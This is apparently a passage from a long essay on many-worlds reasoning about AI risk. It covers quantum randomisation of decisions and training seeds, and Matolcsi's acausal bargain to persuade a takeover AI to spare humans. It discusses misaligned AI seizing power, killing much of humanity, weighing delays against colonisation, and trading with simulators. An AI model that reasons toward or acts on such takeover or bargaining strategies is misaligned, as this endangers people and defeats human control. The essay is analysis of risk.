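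Wei Dai's original choice is easier because the two risks are equal. One commenter on the simulations argued that we should keep the one copy even if we are 99 percent sure that doing so has no special benefit, because nothing is lost by it. The same reasoning favours the generator for anyone undecided between adding up branch weight and Hubinger's diminishing returns. It doesn't apply to someone who gives serious weight to the worst branch or to equality between branches, because some branches are certain to be lost with the generator, while probably none will be lost with the digits.

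## Whether random choices could spread the risk across branches

Anyone who prefers Wei Dai's generator to the digits of pi and e has a reason to turn risks shared across branches into independent ones. Nuño Sempere's *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (February 2022) proposes using a quantum measurement to choose when humanity faces a major decision and the options look about equally promising. Different branches would then follow different strategies, so an unforeseeable mistake would no longer destroy them all.

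### Two strategies instead of one

Suppose each of two strategies has a 50 percent chance of saving humanity, depending on facts that all branches share. If every branch follows the first strategy, either all of them survive or none do. Now suppose a quantum coin gives each strategy half the branch weight, and whether one strategy succeeds is independent of whether the other does.

| | Every branch follows one strategy | A quantum coin chooses |
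|---|---|---|
| Chance that no branches survive | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that half the weight survives | 0% | 50% |
| Chance that all branches survive | 50% | 25% |
| Expected surviving share | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation, ρ | 1 | 0.5 |

The chance that at least one half survives rises from 50 to 75 percent, the figure Sempere gives. He points out that nobody's own chance of survival improves. The coin makes total loss and total survival less likely by the same amount.

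The benefit shrinks as the correlation between the two strategies' successes rises, though they don't have to be fully independent. If the correlation is 0.8, the chance that at least one works is only 55 percent. Two technical approaches to alignment could easily be this correlated, since both will fail if the problem is too hard for us. The coin helps most when the strategies would fail for opposite reasons.

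A commenter on Sempere's post gave an example of this kind. Suppose that either investing in AI research brings a 98 percent risk of catastrophe and not investing brings none, or the reverse is true, and we think the two equally likely. If we read the 98 percent as a share of branches and every branch adopts the same policy, the surviving share will be either 2 percent or 100 percent. If a quantum coin picks the policy, the half of the weight with the safe policy survives, and so does 2 percent of the other half:

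½ × 100% + ½ × 2% = 51%

With the coin, humanity survives in 51 percent of the branch weight, whichever policy is the dangerous one. Since 51 is also the average of 2 and 100, the credence in survival hasn't changed, but ρ has fallen from 0.96 to 0. The commenter compared this to putting $50 on red and $50 on black at roulette instead of $100 on red. The coin makes it certain that humanity is lost in the other 49 percent. The commenter suggested that anyone who thinks it good in itself that humanity survives somewhere should perhaps think it equally bad that a catastrophe happens somewhere.

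Another commenter doubted that the proposal made sense, because in a quantum world anything truly uncertain already varies between branches. Sempere replied that he was thinking of outcomes that are already determined but unknown to us. The commenter then modeled such a case with two fixed numbers, A and B, each a million binary digits long, such as the opening digits of pi and e. Somebody tosses a quantum coin. After heads, humanity dies if A is the product of exactly two primes, and after tails, it dies if B is. At the time of the toss, nobody knows whether either number has this property.

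About one in 50,000 numbers of this size does. If humanity's fate depended on A alone, the chance of losing every branch would be 1 in 50,000. With the coin, that chance falls to 1 in 2.5 billion, but there is a 1 in 25,000 chance of losing half the weight. The commenter was inclined to agree that the coin makes it more likely that some branches survive. But the model includes no other branching, which the commenter found hard to imagine in the real world.

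### What people might randomise

Sempere wanted to use quantum measurements to randomise decisions large enough to affect survival, such as whether a major charitable funder should invest in OpenAI. Choosing the colour of a house this way would make branches differ, but the same AI would kill the residents in all of them. He also considered making quantum random numbers widely available, for instance to cryptocurrency contracts, hoping that some of the resulting differences would matter. He guessed that this might cost less than $10 million and could help against dangers nobody has thought of.

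One person can't easily move much branch weight. In the debate over whether quantum randomness will affect the 2028 election, a commenter imagined a donor who uses a quantum random number to place a $1 million bet that pays 1,000 to 1. In branches with a thousandth of the total weight, the donor wins $1 billion and gives it to a candidate. Even if the money turned a 50-50 race into a certain victory, the scheme would change the winner in only 0.05 percent of the weight.

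*Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup*, a forum post by a user called goedelpilled, proposes randomising AI systems instead of human decisions. Developers would take the random seeds for training from a quantum device and use them, for example, in dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. Each branch would then train a slightly different model, and some of these models might be aligned even if the others weren't. The author gives many-worlds only a 5 percent chance but thinks the idea is worthwhile because it needs just a few lines of code. To keep AI systems reliable, the software could convert most quantum numbers into the same behaviour and let only a small fraction produce large differences. That would also limit the benefit. If branches with 1 percent of the total weight got an unusual model, and half of those models were safe, the scheme would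 save at most 0.5 percent of the total weight.

In 2025 Knight Lee, another forum user, suggested that planetary civilisations should choose their strategies at random. For example, people could agree to draw a random number on a set date. If it fell in the top 5 percent, everyone would follow the advice of Yudkowsky and Soares with less arguing and more urgency, and employees of AI companies would resign if Yudkowsky and Soares told them their work did more harm than good. More reluctant people could insist on acting only if the number fell in the top 1 percent. Lee wanted to reduce what Wei Dai calls logical risk, and hoped that the few surviving civilisations would do a great deal of good.

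Turchin and Yampolskiy had already considered random strategies for civilisations in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. One possible answer is a "Late Great Filter", a danger that destroys every civilisation before it spreads into space. If there is such a filter, earlier civilisations probably tried any sensible plan we might adopt, and died anyway. This resembles a decision theory problem in which Death perfectly predicts any choice you reach by reasoning, and will be waiting tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, whichever he predicts you will choose. Tossing a truly random coin to pick the city gives you an even chance of escaping.

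Humanity could similarly draw lots to decide which technologies to give up or how fast to develop. The random plan can't be very effective, because if it saved one civilisation in ten, we would expect to see some of the survivors. If 100 civilisations have died, Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest making about seven random yes-or-no choices, which give 128 possible combinations and at best about a 1 percent chance of survival. They also note that random choices could themselves kill everyone, since nobody would then follow the best plan, so they suggest first tossing a coin to decide whether to randomise at all. They call the scheme a "plan D", for use when other plans have failed or already been carried out.

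Vladimir Slepnev, who posed the koala problem under the name cousin_it, compared the situation to an exam in which students must guess which fruit the examiner is thinking of. If an equally clever student has already failed, she probably said "apple", so the next student should pick something less obvious instead of choosing at random. Randomising becomes more attractive when a student doesn't know how many others came before. This is a good objection to random strategies for civilisations that arise one after another, but branches exist in parallel. Everyone who splits from the same moment starts with the same information, so they could all reason to the same second-best answer, whereas flipping a coin can lead them to different ones.

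The argument from the Fermi paradox doesn't apply directly to AI. Turchin and Yampolskiy think AI is unlikely to be the filter, because an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread through space, where we might see it. They also recommend a quantum generator for a different reason, which is to keep interested parties from influencing the choice.

### Why Sempere lost enthusiasm

Sempere later added a note that he was "no longer as excited" about the idea, and quoted two comments that had changed his mind. According to the first, there are so many branches that some almost certainly survive anyway, so a deliberate split is astronomically unlikely to determine whether any branch survives. The second commenter relayed a friend's observation that ordinary biology already makes branches diverge. When bodies make egg and sperm cells, single molecular machines shuffle the DNA, and quantum-level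 noise probably affects where they cut. Different people are therefore born in different branches, and the commenter expected society to diverge substantially within a few hundred years at most.

The first comment is right about the goal of saving at least one branch. A reader of *Everett Insurance* made the same point, that alignment already succeeds in some branch unless the laws of physics forbid it. Sempere replied that such branches would be very strange. He pictured a world in which the first few researchers to work out how to build a dangerous AI all die of aneurysms, until governments notice the pattern and ban the research. Such a world has almost no weight. The objection need not undermine his 75 percent if we read that figure as the chance that at least half the weight survives, rather than the chance that at least one branch does.

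The second comment is weaker against a danger that may arrive within years, because new people born over a few hundred years would come too late. But its author also expected noise in the brain to have effects noticeable to others within weeks, and to change some crucial decisions within years. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* estimates how quickly collisions amplify quantum uncertainty. In billiards, about eight collisions are enough to make it uncertain which ball will be hit next. Bumper cars need about 25, and molecules of air or water need less than one.

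Sempere's plan needs no special equipment if an ordinary coin toss is already a quantum event, as that paper argues. An ordinary coin tossed after the branch point would then land differently in different branches, just as a quantum coin would. A commenter had contrasted the quantum coin with a "classical" one, which leaves all branches with the same policy. *apps to randomize your world some using quantum physics* (2009) playfully makes a similar claim about two phone apps. One gets its random numbers from a quantum experiment, and the other from a fixed formula that starts from the clock time. The post holds that many-worlds gives no reason to prefer either app for a single use, which is plausible if the exact moment when someone taps the screen depends on noise in their nerves.

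Even bets on the digits of pi involve quantum chance. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested such bets as an example of non-quantum randomness. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* replies that the digits are fixed and the randomness lies in how people choose which digit to bet on. So in the model with A and B, picking one of the numbers on a whim might spread the risk about as well as tossing a quantum coin.

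Ordinary chance does less to vary outcomes across branches when people decide for reasons that are the same in every branch. A company that holds back a model because its tests went badly will do so in nearly all branches with the same test results. Sempere suspected that many small differences, such as a slightly worse exam result or different small talk, fade away before they affect any important decision. He also suspected that many different histories lead to misaligned AI, much as it is hard to imagine a few chance events preventing the industrial revolution. If he is right, a coin flip could add variation that ordinary chance doesn't, but only if it controls a decision large enough to keep a branch from building misaligned AI.

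### Whether a different seed would help

*Everett Insurance* rests partly on the claim that computers are largely deterministic, which is doubtful for large training runs. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they sometimes made arithmetic errors without warning. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using software that removed other sources of variation. The models predicted text about equally well, but the errors made their parameters drift apart.

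*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's estimate that such a fault occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. The paper reports 7,664 training runs with simulated hardware faults, in which models tolerated infrequent errors, although errors in certain circuits could wreck the training. A chip's existing defects, like the card in the envelope, are the same in every later branch, but many cause errors only at particular temperatures or voltages, which can differ between branches. So large models trained in different branches probably end up with different parameters even if they start from the same seed.

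Models with different parameters may still lead to the same outcome. Suppose 30 percent of seeds would produce a safe model, and nothing else varies. With one ordinary seed for all branches, there is a 30 percent chance that every branch gets a safe model. With a quantum seed, branches with 30 percent of the total weight are certain to get one. But if the training method is so poor that no seed produces a safe model, or so good that nearly every seed does, the quantum seed makes almost no difference. In the experiments on insecure code, the choice of seed didn't affect the verdict for most models.

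In the effort model, a quantum seed slightly widens the spread of effort but does not change the difficulty. If the difficulty is far above anything people could achieve with current methods, every seed will lead to failure. Randomising whether to use those methods at all would be more useful.

One commenter suggested a different benefit from randomness. Suppose saving the world takes 500 units of progress and we expect to make only 100. A gamble with a 1 percent chance of reaching 501 is better than a guarantee of 409. Similarly, if the difficulty is two standard deviations above the average effort, about 2 percent of the weight survives. Doubling the spread of effort without lowering the average raises this to 16 percent. This gain in the expected share comes from choosing a bolder strategy, and it would be just as valuable in a single universe. Choosing between two strategies by coin flip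 can't give a higher expected share than the better of the two.

### When it would be worth the cost

Randomising costs nothing if the options really are equally good. Otherwise it gives some of the weight to an option that people think is worse. If the better strategy has a credence of success of p₁ and the other has p₂, and the coin gives the second a share e of the weight, the expected surviving share falls by

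e × (p₁ − p₂)

A person who values branches in proportion to their weight should never accept a worse average outcome to spread risk across them. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* illustrates this with a trolley that threatens the same person in ten universes. One button has a 10 percent chance of saving all ten copies, and the other uses a quantum generator to save exactly one. Both save one life on average. The post's only reason for favoring the second button is that the survivor might someday travel to the other universes and rescue the rest. It adds that the benefit could be negligible if universes already differ a great deal, and that more variety could also make the worst universe worse.

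Someone who, like Hubinger, sees diminishing returns in the share of branches that survive might accept a slightly smaller expected share even without any hope of rescue. In Lee's lottery, for example, suppose the usual strategy has a 20 percent chance of success and the stricter one has 15 percent, that the two are independent, and that each depends entirely on facts the branches share. If the lottery gives the stricter strategy 5 percent of the weight, the expected surviving share falls from 20 percent to 19.75 percent, but the chance that at least 5 percent of the weight survives rises from 20 percent to 32 percent. If the value of the future is the square root of the surviving share, its expected value rises from 0.200 to about 0.223.

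This gain depends on many-worlds being true. In a single universe, the lottery just lowers humanity's chance of survival by a quarter of a percentage point. The expected gain outweighs the expected loss only for someone whose credence in many-worlds is above about 10 percent. Goedelpilled's credence of 5 percent would not be enough, although a quantum seed has a much smaller downside than a lottery over national policy.

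The gain also shrinks if ordinary chance already spreads some of the risk across branches. Suppose 5 percent of the weight would follow the stricter strategy anyway, because of a different election result or a change of leadership at a company. If the lottery moves another 5 percent, it raises the value by only about 0.007, less than a third as much as before. The loss from running the lottery stays the same, so the required credence in many-worlds rises to about 27 percent.

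People can often diversify better without the coin. If two research programmes can run side by side, and success in either would save humanity, they should fund both in every branch. If the programmes are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of success, funding both gives a 75 percent chance that humanity survives in every branch, whereas the coin gives a 75 percent chance that it survives in at least half the branches by weight. Splitting the money may make each programme less likely to succeed, but the loss would have to be large to make the coin preferable. The coin is useful mainly for choices that exclude each other, such as whether to halt or continue developing advanced AI.

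People would also have to obey the random result. Lee's plan needs employees at many companies to resign when the number comes up, and Turchin and Yampolskiy assume that the world can already coordinate on a single policy. In branches where the coin picks the option that looks worse, everyone would know that they could improve their own chances by ignoring it. People would therefore be most willing to honour quantum choices between options they can't rank. To spread the risk, those options would also have to be important enough to affect survival and fail for different reasons.

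## Whether surviving branches could help lost ones

People in one branch can't send anything to another, but Matolcsi's bargain in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* doesn't require contact. If humanity survives in some branches and settles much of the universe, he wants people there to simulate civilisations like ours, realistically enough that an AI that had just taken over one of them couldn't tell it was simulated. If the AI left the humans there alive and free, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed the humans, it could expect at most a server to run on.

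Suppose an AI takes over in a lost branch and wants only to make paperclips. It knows that it might be in one of these tests. Sparing humanity would gain it ten planets if it is in a test and lose it one if it isn't. Matolcsi thinks most AIs should accept this deal. The AI would have to change its own code to protect the people on Earth before it became clever enough to tell whether it was in a test. It could then conquer the rest of the universe. Forum writers call such a deal acausal trade, meaning an exchange between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's actions.

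### What the survivors can afford

Suppose that sparing humanity costs an AI a fraction c of the universe it would otherwise control, and that people in each surviving branch give up a fraction f of theirs. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches gains from the deal if

μ × f > (1 − μ) × c

The left side is what the survivors pay, and the right side is what the AIs in lost branches give up, both weighted by branch weight. Ten planets for one is enough only if the surviving share μ is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If it is 1 percent, the survivors have to pay more than 99 planets for each planet spared. (Matolcsi says ten is a made-up number, which the survivors would adjust.)

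A forecaster's credence in survival doesn't appear in the formula. Anna and Clara both put survival at 50 percent. If Anna is right, the survivors can rescue the lost branches for slightly more than one planet each. If Clara is right, either every branch survives and none needs rescue, or every branch is lost and none can offer the AI anything. An AI that shared Clara's view would conclude from its own takeover that no other branch had survived to make an offer.

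Running more simulations doesn't increase what the survivors can offer the AI. Soares imagines that humanity survives in a billionth of the branch weight and simulates the AI a trillion times there. The AI might then think it is a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than not. But if it cares about the total number of paperclips, it will compare what it gives up with everything the survivors can offer, regardless of how many copies they run. Matolcsi agrees that a perfectly rational AI of that kind would do this. He would still run the simulations, because a young AI might not be perfectly rational and might be swayed more by the odds of being in one.

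Soares puts the threshold at which survivors' resources run out at a 2⁻⁷⁵ share of branches (about 2.6 × 10⁻²³). If a civilisation can reach about 4 × 10²² stars, survivors with that share could buy each lost branch roughly one star by giving away everything they owned. With a share of one in a billion, the same sacrifice would buy each lost branch about 40 trillion stars.

The AI's main loss from sparing humanity may be delay. The fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would kill everyone on it. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks the AI could lose up to one part in 100 million per year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from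 AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and that keeping them only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might use about a trillionth of its resources.

The table gives the smallest surviving share at which the survivors could cover each of these costs.

| What sparing humanity costs the AI | If survivors give everything | If survivors give a millionth |
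|---|---|---|
| one star, with no delay | 2⁻⁷⁵ | 1 in 38 quadrillion |
| a trillionth of its resources (uploads) | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| a year's delay, by Ord's figure | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
| a year's delay, with aliens approaching | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

Soares's threshold is therefore too low if the AI minds waiting. A share of one in a billion is trillions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵, yet by Ord's figure survivors would have to spend a fifth of everything they owned to pay for a year's delay. If aliens were approaching, the survivors would need ten times what they owned. Whether the share is above roughly one in a few thousand matters more here than whether it can be as small as 2⁻⁷⁵.

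Above that level, the bargain requires surprisingly little. Matolcsi imagines dividing the universe equally among everyone now alive. About 80 people would then own a hundred-millionth of it, which would be enough to get an AI facing the worst delay in the table to accept the bargain if half the branch weight survived. If a fifth survived, it would take the shares of about 320 people.

Soares also objected that not every AI would want paperclips. Some might want giant gold obelisks, and the survivors wouldn't know which kind had killed the people in the lost branches. A commenter on Matolcsi's post estimated that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, there would be far too many possible AIs for the survivors to compensate. Matolcsi replied that no single branch has to compensate them all. Each surviving civilisation can use a quantum device to pick one kind of AI at random, with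 each kind as likely to be picked as it is to arise. An AI with very unusual goals is then compensated in very few branches, but it also takes over in very few, so the ratio in the formula doesn't change.

### Near relatives and distant cousins

The people with the strongest reason to help a lost branch are those whose own branch split from it shortly before the end, because they would remember the same friends and the same fear of dying. But if the outcome was already settled when the branches split, almost none of these people survive either. Soares thinks this rules out rescue by anyone the dead would recognise as themselves.

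Branches that split off generations earlier are more likely to include a population that could handle AI. Soares calls such a population "dath ilan", after a more competent version of Earth in Yudkowsky's fiction. He sees three problems with relying on such populations. They may care more about populations closer to their own, they have a vast number of lost civilisations to rescue, and they can't easily tell which ones really existed.

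Matolcsi has a good answer to the second problem. An earlier branch point adds lost branches, but it also adds surviving ones, and only the ratio matters. For example, suppose a billionth of the weight is like dath ilan and the rest is like Earth. Each surviving civilisation can toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of about a billion lost ones, then spend a millionth of its wealth on it. On average, every lost civilisation gets a millionth of a billionth of a universe, or about 40 million stars. (That would still be too little for an AI that minded even a day's delay.)

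Soares compared the third problem to a box of gas that started out squeezed into one corner and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the molecules, but almost none would return to the corner if run backwards in time. Similarly, he thought, distant cousins could imagine endless plausible civilisations that AI might have destroyed, but most of these never had any appreciable branch weight, and the cousins would waste nearly all their payments on them. He guessed that even after spending the resources of whole stars on research, they would be at least 50 bits short of knowing whom to pay. Each missing bit halves the payment that reaches a real civilisation. With a surviving share of one in a billion, 50 missing bits would cut the 40 trillion stars to about a thirtieth of a star.

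Matolcsi replied that the survivors don't need to identify anyone. He imagined a universe with two AIs, one real and one in a simulation run by aliens. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews, and their worlds look different. God tells both that one of them is simulated, and that the simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up a simulated planet. Neither can tell which it is, so both should give up a planet, even though the aliens never copied the real AI or knew what it wanted. The AI in a lost branch has as much trouble recognising a real history as the survivors have inventing one, so the missing bits cancel out.

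Soares conceded the point while the two men were arranging a $100 bet, to be decided by judges. He accepted that survivors could even avoid inventing civilisations, by waiting for a real alien species to launch a dangerous AI and making their offer to that AI. The LessWrong page *All of So8res's Comments + Replies* (So8res is his username) marks two of the comments that used the argument as no longer endorsed. Another commenter still thought Soares had been right the first time, because an ideal reasoner would notice that most invented histories don't match any real branch.

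The concession removes the 50-bit penalty but doesn't make the surviving share any larger. Soares also still objects that if survivors can make offers to AIs they meet in space, so can any other species. He therefore expects that an AI might store copies of human minds and sell them to aliens, whose reasons for buying might have little to do with our welfare. He now grants that some of the buyers would be keeping a bargain like Matolcsi's.

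### Whether they would want to pay

Matolcsi would give away ten planets to save one, which is a bad deal for anyone who adds up value across branches. He admits this, but says he would make the trade anyway because he doesn't want AI to kill his friends and their children. Someone who shared Hubinger's view that returns diminish might also accept, since a planet with the only surviving humans in a lost branch could be worth more than the tenth planet, or the billionth, in a surviving branch. Soares suspects that survivors would find better uses for their matter. One commenter suggested that they could recreate Earth in their own universe without giving an AI anything.

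People today also cannot bind the survivors to keep a promise made now. A commenter compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on them. Buck Shlegeris warned that such promises could expose people to blackmail, and Matolcsi settled for a weaker one. He promised to argue for the plan and contribute to it if he lives to see humanity win and nobody has found a serious new objection.

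In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimated about a 75 percent chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. He assumed that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody outbids the friends of humanity. His estimate includes trade with aliens as well as human survivors, and counts any aliens that an AI might meet in our own universe. A reader of Redwood Research's version put trade with aliens at 5 to 10 percent and rescue by humans in other branches at only about 1 percent. The reader expected that if AI kills us, the result will have been settled well in advance, and the surviving branches will be too sparse to have much to bargain with.

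Greenblatt's figure is much higher, but he still guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of everyone alive, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. The seizure of power itself could kill billions, and a reward worth a billionth of the universe won't persuade an AI to accept a lower chance of winning the rest. In comments on Matolcsi's post, he added that an AI might have to decide whom to kill before it could predict its distant trading partners.

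### If every branch fails

Greenblatt uses an insurance pool to explain the role of aliens. In the example, three planets each face an independent 50 percent risk from AI. Each species agrees that if it survives, it will spend up to a thousandth of its resources paying the AIs on the other planets to spare the species there. A species then dies only if all three planets fail, so its risk falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. But if a single fact about alignment decides all three outcomes, the risk stays at 50 percent, because the planets all fail together and no surviving species is left to pay.

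Soares expects failures in such a pool to be highly correlated. He also doubts that competent species would join one with us, and compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour trying to buy cancer insurance. Greenblatt answers that the pool only needs to include species that seem about as competent as we are. Even if the facts about alignment fall in the worst tenth of possibilities, he thinks more than 0.1 percent of those species would survive. If each survivor then gave a thousandth of its resources, a lost planet would have about a millionth of a universe to offer its AI, which would be enough to cover every entry in the table.

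The pool fails completely only if no one survives anywhere. In the discussion of the koalas, cousin_it and Wei Dai distinguished "quantum doors" from "logical doors". A quantum door would let one branch help another, as Matolcsi's bargain is meant to do. A logical door would have to lead to a world with different mathematics. If only quantum doors exist, Wei Dai has a practical reason to prefer the random number generator to the digits of pi and e, since the surviving branches could help the lost ones. If the digits match, no branch survives to help the others, and help could come only from a world where the digits don't match, which is impossible.

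Some decision theorists nevertheless take trade with impossible worlds seriously. Greenblatt mentions a version of a puzzle called counterfactual mugging that uses the 20th digit of pi. Suppose a reliable predictor who doesn't know the digit offers you a deal. If the digit is even, you pay $100. If it is odd, you receive $10,000, but only if the predictor thinks you would have paid had it been even. Accepting is clearly sensible before you look up the digit. The digit is in fact even, so you owe $100, and there is no branch in which anyone collects the $10,000. Under updateless decision theory, you should still pay, because the theory recommends the policy that looked best before you knew the digit.

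An AI that followed this theory might spare humanity even if alignment was so hard that every branch failed. Its reward would come in the impossible world where alignment was easy and humans survived to reward AIs that would have been merciful. Since humanity survives in no real branch, credence would determine how much those humans could offer after all. The AI would have to weight the reward by the probability that it, or someone, gave to easy alignment before working out the truth. One commenter argued that the relevant probability for this kind of trade is such an earlier estimate, perhaps 15 percent, rather than Soares's 2⁻⁷⁵.

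This is a much weaker hope than a quantum door. Another commenter objected that he cares only about the real world and sees no reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist. Soares, who accepts some bargains of this kind, compared the insurance pool to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. An AI should agree to ignore a fact only if the deal is worth more than what it could gain by using the fact, and the difficulty of alignment is very useful for an AI to know. Matolcsi also points out that to keep its promise, the AI must ensure its more powerful successors never harm humans, which means solving much of the alignment problem itself. If that is mathematically impossible, and not just too hard for humans, the AI couldn't guarantee our safety even if it wanted the reward.
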